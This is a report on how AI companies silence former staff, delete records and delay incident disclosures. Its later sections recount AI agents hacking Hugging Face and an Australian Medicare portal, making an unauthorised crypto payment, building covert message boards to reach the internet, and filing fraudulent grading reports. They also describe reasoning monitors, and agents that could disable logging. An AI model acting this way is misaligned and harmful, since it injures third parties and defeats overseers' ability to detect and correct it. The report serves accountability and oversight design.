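4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

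The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would excuse some leaks. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before leaking. The first principle on its own would stop a company from punishing criticism but still let it keep all its secrets.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never linked them to vested shares. He said Anthropic had decided that even this limited use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since the start of June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the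 company wouldn't enforce it against people raising safety concerns.

McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, replied that his own agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic began removing the clauses about two weeks after Piper's first article, which suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted the change. People who accept severance pay in return for silence at least get something new, while OpenAI's former staff only got to keep what they had already earned. Either way, the public doesn't hear the criticism and doesn't know why.

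### Lifetime clauses at Google DeepMind

Two years later a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in London. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October 2026 over Google's growing involvement in military AI. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to ignore it. Her former colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

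The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November after reading one contract and interviewing two employees. Both employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job. This differs from OpenAI's method because new recruits have no vested shares to lose, though they also have little idea what they might later want to say.

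In response, a Google executive told staff that the company doesn't apply the restriction to people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new recruits so that the restriction ends when their employment does. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts haven't changed.

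Employees want Google to remove the clause from those contracts as well. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by removing it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats one employee's conclusion: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Another possibility is that a lawyer copied the clause from an old template and amending several thousand contracts is a nuisance, but OpenAI wrote to its former employees within a week of Piper's first article.

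Nobody outside Google knows how many people have the lifetime clause, and there is no public example of the clause suppressing a particular safety finding. The contract is good evidence that Google had the power to object to criticism, and the employees' fears are evidence that the clause discouraged some of it.

### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta did enforce such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy. Her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, contains allegations about Facebook's effects on teenagers and its work with the Chinese government on censorship tools. Meta says the book contains several false claims.

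She had signed a severance agreement when she left Meta, and the company took her to arbitration, accusing her of breaking it. Within days of the book's publication, an arbitrator issued an interim ruling that stopped her from promoting it. The arbitrator had to consider whether she had probably broken the contract, which hardly depended on whether the book was true. The order didn't bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller, but she couldn't defend it in interviews.

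The ruling was still in force in November 2026, when Sarah Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) reports that she told the audience she couldn't discuss her own case. Earlier that year, after taking legal advice, she sat in silence on stage at the Hay literary festival. She is suing Meta over the restrictions, and the company calls the lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies of her book.

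Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the order. Meta said at the time that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement.

Her case concerns social media, and a memoir is more hostile than a technical warning. A company might never take legal action against a former AI researcher who published a sober account of a failed test. But a similar contract would give the company similar powers, so the researcher would be relying on its restraint.

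Wynn-Williams did testify to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, a month after the ruling. It is much harder for a company to stop someone from speaking to legislators than to reporters, and most whistleblower laws make the same distinction.

### What the law protects

No single American law protects people who warn about AI. The table compares the main rules that might apply to a frontier AI company, including one that is still a bill.

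| Law | Who it covers | Which dangers count | To whom one may speak | Consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule 21F-17 (since 2011) | Anyone, including former staff | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Fines |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders, and the employee's legal fees |
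| EU Whistleblower Directive (for the AI Act since August 2026) | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws | The company and authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Penalties set by each country |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Current and former workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes, breaches of legal duties, cover-ups | The company and regulators, and the press under certain conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
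| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees (contractors too in one version) | Substantial and specific dangers to the public, and violations of law | The company and the government | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

**Rule 21F-17** forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's terms alone can violate the rule. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million because its agreements let clients answer the agency's questions but not contact it first. The rule also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

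The rule doesn't cover danger as such. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon isn't a securities complaint on its own, but it becomes one if the company falsely told investors that its tests had found no such danger.

**SB 53**, a law written for AI, forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting certain dangers. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also limits the possible causes to ones such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. A chatbot that encouraged 40 people to harm themselves would not qualify, because it would involve too few people and a cause the law does not cover.

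SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a risk assessor, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who came across the same evidence. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. It is also unclear how far SB 53 protects people who have already left, although it forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting. The law also requires companies to report certain incidents, so a failure to report one is another violation an employee can disclose.

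**The EU rules** combine two laws, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 and the AI Act. The directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and the list has included the whole AI Act since 2 August 2026. People can't sign these rights away. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for confidential reports about AI. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A release that breaks no specific prohibition could therefore still be a breach if the company did little about a danger it had found.

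**The UK's law** comes closest to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It covers danger to any individual's health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law, and it voids any part of a contract that would prevent a protected disclosure. But it protects only disclosures of information, so a former employee who told a reporter "I don't trust that company" would not qualify unless she added some facts. No regulator fines companies for writing void clauses, and someone who suffers retaliation has to bring her own claim.

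The British government also plans to restrict non-disclosure agreements. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone, even if they had signed such an agreement. As he described it, the change would not protect a researcher who raised concerns about a model. Wynn-Williams welcomed the plan but wants it to cover existing agreements and to protect AI insiders.

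Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment would also protect contractors. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues assessed them.

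They point out that the phrase has been part of American law for decades, but only for government employees. Courts haven't read it as requiring people to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's is the exception. Grassley's bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' claims into arbitration, a protection whose importance is clear from Wynn-Williams's case.

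### A former researcher who wants to tell a newspaper

Suppose a researcher leaves a frontier AI company, which then releases a model she helped test. The release is legal. Based partly on an internal test the company hasn't published, she thinks there is a 3% chance that someone will use the model to kill hundreds of people. She wants to tell a newspaper.

If she worked in San Francisco, American law would give her very little help. Rule 21F-17 would protect her only if she went to the SEC about a securities violation. SB 53 probably covers a danger this grave and the job she held, but it doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper. Grassley's bill, if Congress passed it, would protect reports to her employer or the government, but not to the press. The company could sue her for revealing the test, and she would have no whistleblower law to rely on.

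She might succeed if she worked in London, because danger to health or safety counts there whether or not the release is legal. The company would say that a 3% chance of an attack doesn't make danger "likely", as the statute requires. She could answer that people are in danger whenever they face a 3% chance of dying in an attack, just as a driver with bad brakes endangers passengers who get home safely. Her reading seems more natural, but each member of the public would face a far smaller chance than 3%, and a tribunal might disagree.

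She would also have to justify going to a newspaper. In general, she must have first raised the matter with the company or a regulator, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. She must not do it for money, and her choice must be reasonable in the circumstances. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she can skip some of these steps. She would not find out whether she had met the conditions until after the article appeared.

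In Paris or Berlin, her main difficulty would be that the release is lawful. She would need reasonable grounds to think the company had breached the AI Act, for instance by failing to act on its own test. Then she would normally have to report to the authorities and give them three months to respond, or up to six in some cases. She could go straight to the public if the danger were imminent or obvious, or if she had reason to think the authorities wouldn't deal with it.

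In all three places, she could split her warning, taking the internal test to an authority that the local law recognises and giving the newspaper only her opinion of what the company has published. A non-disclosure agreement wouldn't prevent her from giving that opinion, because it reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement clause would, at least in San Francisco, where nothing in the table would cancel the clause for a newspaper interview.

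She could also speak anonymously, as more and more people do. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and other large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Its six cases with named insiders took place over many years. But anonymity can fail. According to AIWI's collection of cases, in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to identify who had access to the information. If only twelve people had read the report on her test, the company might be able to guess who had talked without using AI. The collection relies on published reports, and AIWI didn't ask the companies to confirm them.

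### Why employers want confidentiality

Companies have sensible reasons for not wanting former staff to speak freely. Transformer describes executives' fears that employees would release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company would become impossible to manage. Colleagues might stop putting frank doubts in writing if any of them could end up in a newspaper. A former employee can also be wrong. She might have seen a test fail without learning that engineers later fixed the fault, and the company might be unable to correct her without publishing details of its safeguards.

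These are mostly arguments for non-disclosure agreements, which few critics want to abolish. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, another Right to Warn signatory, distinguishes trade secrets from the much larger category of confidential information. He defines trade secrets as details of how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information also includes internal discussions, and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A company could protect its trade secrets and still let people disclose that a safety test had gone badly.

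Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person isn't liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. According to Whistleblower Network News, the law firm representing the OpenAI whistleblowers published a fact sheet arguing that the company's agreements potentially violated this act. The act wouldn't protect someone whose only complaint was that a lawful product release was dangerous.

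The case for non-disparagement clauses is weaker, because a company can answer public criticism in public. The best argument for them is that they help people settle disputes. A company that dismisses a manager may pay her more if it knows the quarrel is over, and she may want the company to stop criticising her too. A ban on all such clauses would remove that option, but the law could void them only for statements about risks to the public, much as the first principle of the Right to Warn letter proposed. Some departing employees might then receive smaller severance payments. Trade secrets would be as well protected as before, and OpenAI's former staff could have criticised published safety tests without worrying about losing their shares.

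## Deleting records

A former researcher who says a model failed a safety test needs the company's records to support her claim. If the company no longer has the test transcript, it can truthfully say that it has no record of a failure.

### Three ways for a record to go missing

Suppose engineers at a frontier AI company discuss a worrying test result. They could talk by phone, which would create no record. They could use a chat program that erases messages after a day. Or they could write emails and delete them when they learn that a regulator is about to investigate. In all three cases, someone who looks for the discussion a year later will find nothing, but American law treats the three very differently.

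Companies have no general duty to write things down. Some laws require particular records, such as accounts, but engineers can usually discuss a test by phone without breaking any rule. Deleting old files on a routine schedule is normally legal too, because every organisation has to clear them out and can't know which ones somebody will want years later. Once a company expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it knows roughly who will want its records and why. It also has a reason to delete the damaging ones, so the law requires it to keep all the relevant ones.

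A company's duty to preserve records begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. A letter threatening to sue would normally be enough, but a vague sense that somebody might sue one day would not. The company must then impose a litigation hold, which means switching off automatic deletion and telling staff not to delete files.

### What courts can do

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records in US federal lawsuits. It applies when a party should have kept records but lost them by not taking reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures that go no further than repairing the harm. Harsher penalties require "specific intent" to deprive the other side of the information (Allman, 2024). In that case, the judge may tell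 jurors that they can or must assume the lost records were unfavourable, or may decide the case against the party that lost them.

Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the unfavourable assumption even when a party was merely careless. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, the new rule ended this for electronic records but not for physical ones. In those courts, a careless company might therefore be penalised more for losing an engineer's paper notebook than for losing the same notes from a chat program. The rule's drafters wanted to reduce waste. They wrote in their explanatory note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, that fear of severe sanctions had led companies to spend too much on keeping records.

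Destroying records can also be a crime. Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a federal agency's investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519*. The investigation need not have started, because the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, covers intent to obstruct an "actual or contemplated" one. But prosecutors have to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if an automatic timer deleted the records.

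### Google's disappearing chats

Google lost years of evidence because many staff chats had history off by default, and the system automatically and permanently deleted their messages after 24 hours. Employees could turn history on, but only one chat at a time. When Google came to expect lawsuits over its market power, it kept this default and left employees to decide which chats to save.

The U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Google over its search business, argued in a court filing that Google should have suspended the deletions in mid-2019, when it expected the case. The department alleged that few if any of the employees concerned changed the setting, so Google destroyed a whole category of written messages every day for nearly four years. It also said that Google had falsely assured it in November 2019 that a legal hold "suspends auto-deletion". A judge in a different case had also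 looked into the same chats.

That case began in August 2020, when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato heard witnesses on the missing chats and found that Google had willfully failed to preserve them. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule doesn't call for perfection, and that nobody had shown any harm. Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages* reports that a spokesperson also said Google had produced over 3 million documents, including thousands of chats. Those documents don't help anyone work out what was in the deleted chats. Donato thought Google could simply have set the system to save every chat.

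The judge told jurors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) that they "may infer" the deleted chats contained evidence unfavourable to Google. He didn't require them to draw that inference, and he didn't decide the case against Google himself over the lost messages. The jury found unanimously for Epic, but it had heard 45 witnesses, so nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered.

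Donato's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) also describes "even more troubling evidence" from the trial. Employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep messages secret. People across the company understood that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation. By then, staff were choosing where to talk based on which messages would be kept, so the chat setting was no longer just clearing out old files.

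Two other federal judges criticised Google's conduct without imposing a penalty for it. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the Justice Department's search case, thought the failure to preserve chats might warrant sanctions. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the department's online advertising case, criticised Google's disregard for the rules on destroying evidence, according to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Both found enough in the surviving evidence to rule against Google.

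Letting jurors assume that missing messages were bad is a sensible way to decide a lawsuit but a weak deterrent, because jurors still have to guess how bad the messages were. If the real messages were worse than the jurors imagine, the company gained by deleting them, much as a company with a very bad test result gains by staying silent in Dye's model. The assumption also doesn't replace the lost information. If the chats had described a dangerous fault in an AI model, nobody could have learned how to fix it from a verdict against the company.

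### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

At OpenAI, people decided to delete two particular datasets, and the company has spent years arguing over whether it must say why. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, a website of unauthorised copies. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022. Authors later sued for copyright infringement, and the judge in the case, Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, set out how OpenAI's explanation changed:

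- In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".
- In January 2025 Michael Trinh, a lawyer at OpenAI, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's lawyers told him not to answer further questions, because of legal privilege.
- In June 2025 OpenAI tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that didn't mention non-use.
- In July 2025 it said it did not believe there were any "non-privileged reasons" for the deletion.

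OpenAI (2025) denied any "flip-flopping". It said it had always treated the reasons as privileged, and that there had been "no crime or fraud, only fair use".

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege, partly by changing its position. She ordered it to hand over its written communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion, according to the New York Daily News (2025), which is suing OpenAI. Stein set her order aside in February 2026. He reasoned that a company can say it had stopped using some data without revealing legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up its privilege. He called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and one of its instructions to Trinh "improper", but he didn't think either justified taking the privilege away.

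Judges Wang and Stein both refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, which Judge Williams had applied to Meta's documents. The authors suing OpenAI argued that it had deleted the datasets while facing "substantial legal uncertainty" about its conduct, but the judges did not think this was enough to support a claim that OpenAI had destroyed evidence. An AI company could probably make the same defense if it deleted a worrying test result while the law on dangerous models was unsettled and nobody had threatened to sue. OpenAI had also recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, which helped its case, though the authors say these versions are incomplete.

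It is hard to believe that OpenAI deleted the datasets only because it wasn't using them. According to the author plaintiffs in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted, and it has presumably stopped using others. They also say that staff called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2", after the pirate site. But a lawyer might properly advise a client to get rid of pirated books, since keeping them could add to the infringement. Roiphe, an outside lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, said it would be "remarkable" if OpenAI's law firms had recommended destroying evidence.

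To keep the advice secret, OpenAI told the court that it would not argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was legal. Nearly two years after OpenAI first explained why it had deleted the data, the authors suing it still didn't have a full account of its reasons.

In July 2026 the New York Times, the Daily News and other outlets asked a federal judge to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The outlets accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are still allegations, and OpenAI didn't immediately comment.

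No one has shown that Google's chats or OpenAI's datasets contained findings about the dangers of AI, but a company could use the same methods on such findings. It could let a default setting erase staff discussions of a failed test, or delete the test's results on a lawyer's advice and then keep the advice secret.

### Which AI records matter

Four types of record are especially useful to someone investigating a dangerous model:

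| Record | What it can show | Whether anyone can recreate it |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | Exactly what the model did, so that others can check the score | Often, if the company still has the model |
| Agent logs | What an agent did during real work | Rarely, because the files and systems it worked on have changed |
| Model checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When a dangerous behaviour first appeared | Only by repeating the training |
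| Staff chats about results | What people knew, and when | No |

Storage cost is an ordinary reason to delete some records. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week and each task produces one megabyte of text, a year of logs takes up 52 terabytes and costs about $1,000 a month to keep, so cost is a poor excuse for deleting text. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so keeping a thousand of them would cost $40,000 a month. The company could reasonably keep only a few dozen.

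Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Logs can contain medical questions, passwords and customers' code, which can't be stolen from a company that has deleted them. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete transcripts of safety tests, because the users in them are usually invented.

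### An agent log deleted after 30 days

Suppose an AI company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days. On day 0, an agent doing routine programming uses an employee's password to copy files from another machine. No alarm goes off, and the company deletes the log on day 30. On day 45, a security engineer investigating something else notices the login in the other machine's records, which the company keeps for 90 days.

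The time of the login matches the agent's task. But without the log she can't tell whether the agent went looking for the password, someone carelessly left it in the instructions, or a person logged in at the same moment. The company could honestly record the event as an unexplained login. Nobody has suppressed anything so far, because nobody knew the log was important when the software erased it.

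The company still has the logs from day 15 onwards, and it loses another day's worth every night. If a software update on day 20 happened to stop the behaviour, only the logs from days 15 to 20 could show whether the agent had done it again. The last of those logs will disappear on day 50, so they will all be gone if a manager puts the matter on the agenda for the following week.

An unexplained login probably doesn't oblige the company to stop deleting logs. But it would have to stop if its lawyer wrote on day 46 that a federal agency was likely to investigate. If the company then left the timer on, it would be failing to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and a manager who left it on so that the logs would disappear could be committing a crime. Prosecutors would need evidence of his intent, and the best evidence might be in a chat that the company also deletes automatically.

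### Whether an AI company has destroyed risk evidence

None of these cases shows an AI company destroying evidence of how dangerous its models are. The closest is the allegation that Meta deleted evidence of harm to children in virtual reality, which concerns headsets rather than AI models.

The lack of a proven case is only slightly reassuring. Google's deletions came to light because its opponents could demand records and question its staff under oath, which a reporter or an invited evaluator can't do.

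### Retention periods and tamper-evident logs

Companies could start by keeping logs longer. If half of the remaining unnoticed incidents are discovered each month, a company that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted the log in half of all cases before anyone looks for it. Keeping logs for 90 days would reduce that share to an eighth, and 180 days would reduce it to about 2%. The EU's AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months. That category includes hiring software but doesn't necessarily include an AI company's internal agents.

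Keeping every conversation for six months would reduce users' privacy, so a company could delete most logs sooner and keep only those that set off an alarm, plus a random 1% of the rest. If an agent does a million tasks a week and misbehaves in one of every 5,000, the random sample would contain about two examples from each week even if no alarm went off. Google's experience also suggests that administrators, rather than individual employees, should control the deletion setting during a litigation hold.

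A tamper-evident log would expose the quiet removal of an entry, which longer retention doesn't prevent. For each new entry, the software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash. Changing or removing an entry then changes every later hash. The company could recalculate them all to hide the change, so each day it would send the latest hash to an outside auditor. The auditor could compare it with the log later and wouldn't have to read the log until then.

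The company could still erase a user's conversation for privacy reasons, but it would keep the hash, the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved the deletion. An auditor couldn't recover the text, but if she saw that a manager had approved 40 deletions in the week after a failed test, she would know what to ask about.

A tamper-evident log can't capture a phone call, and it doesn't help if an agent switches off logging before it misbehaves. A separate machine that the agent can't reach could catch the shutdown by checking every minute that the log is still running.

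## Delaying or withholding reports of incidents

A company can keep a complete log of an incident and still tell nobody about it. Its staff may not have read the log, or they may have read it and decided that the event was too minor to report, or never contacted the organisation whose computers an AI agent broke into. A company can also describe an incident too vaguely for anyone to recognise it, or give an investigator very little information. By its own account, OpenAI did some of these things in 2026, and California accuses it of giving an investigator very little information.

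### Failing to notice and choosing not to tell

When a company doesn't report an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it missed the incident or hid it. Knowing when someone at the company learned what happened helps distinguish the two. If nobody knew yet, the company may have been careless, but it wasn't concealing anything. Once someone knows, the company is choosing not to report, though a delay is sometimes defensible. For example, if an AI agent got into someone else's computer, the company may need a few days to work out whose it was.

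In mid-October, OpenAI added four cases to its public list of misbehaving agents. All four had happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made an unauthorised payment, which OpenAI discovered about three months later.

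A company's earlier decisions about monitoring affect which incidents it notices. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. But such monitors may become less useful. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Monitors can also misbehave. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

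One part of a company may also have information that another part needs but doesn't get. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. The security team rebuilt the software that hosted it, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

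### OpenAI's incidents, May to November 2026

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents start leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a software store inside OpenAI, and use it to reach the internet |
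| 19 June | An agent breaks into an Australian Medicare data portal |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords online and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach internally |
| 4–5 September | Outside researchers reveal that agents had filled a German wiki with posts, and OpenAI admits it had not disclosed this |
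| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency responsible for Medicare |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more cases and a voluntary reporting framework |
| 29 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 October | OpenAI's public list has reached 19 cases |
| 16 November | California sues, stating that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times |

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

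OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI told Australia 83 days later. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so failure to notice can explain at most the first 54 days of the delay. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the remaining 29 days.

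OpenAI informed Hugging Face much faster, within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. But Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion and would have been looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was looking for anything. The difference in timing is consistent with a company disclosing only what others are about to find out, but also with a security team working through a long list of old incidents without an alert showing which one was urgent.

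The way OpenAI told Australia caused further delay. It emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where the public sends tips about weaknesses in government websites. The email explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server and had read internal files, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, handled it as an ordinary tip. Staff first saw it after almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to the agency's head of cybersecurity would probably have avoided most of the agency's delay, though its slow handling was not OpenAI's fault.

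Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal its breach of an Australian health department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It wrote, "We also should have handled our response better," which admits poor handling but not concealment.

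A vague public report can leave the victim of an incident unaware of it. In one case that OpenAI published in October, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI rated the case critical but didn't name the website or the country, and it didn't immediately answer when Forlini asked. Leaving out the name makes sense until the weakness is fixed, but an official who runs a hospital statistics site can't tell from that description whether to check the server. A company can avoid this problem by stating when it told the owner.

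### An incident that fitted no category

On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

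OpenAI pointed out that the rules don't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no security breach or measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found the same gap in Europe's code for AI developers. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the posts, but it could still have described them. It had reason to, because agents that write thousands of messages on a stranger's website are a warning sign even if they cause no damage.

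OpenAI set its own rules for reporting incidents in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and anyone whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay them further.

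The public will therefore usually wait longest to hear about incidents that have a victim. This delay is sensible if the victim needs time to fix a weakness, but only if the company tells the victim at once. A separate, much shorter deadline for telling the victim would be a useful addition. OpenAI also decides which cases belong on which track, as a company would under any voluntary scheme.

### Nineteen published cases and more than eighty admitted ones

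By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. A month later, the California Department of Justice stated in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The two figures may count different things, so the difference between them does not show that OpenAI hid at least 61 incidents.

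OpenAI's list covers misalignment, a broad term for a model doing something its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. Some of the published cases involve models that concealed mistakes or invented data, which California might not count as a loss of control. California's figure covers only testing, while OpenAI planned its framework for training and deployment as well. If only ten of the published cases are among the 80, at least 70 remain unpublished rather than 61.

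One published case can also contain many events. One report describes 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself, including to ignore its developer's messages. Another covers two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded files to public websites, which may be why Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October and Forlini dates it to January. If the figure of 80 counts events, the 19 published cases could account for many more than 19 of the 80. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, could count as one loss of control or as hundreds.

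The figures also come from different dates, and we have only California's wording for the larger one. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing one line for each of the 80 cases, giving the date, the type of behaviour, whether the agent reached anyone else's computer, and when OpenAI told that computer's owner.

### California's complaint about the subpoenas

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates his subpoena to 29 September. A court can enforce a subpoena, but not the letter in which a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report.

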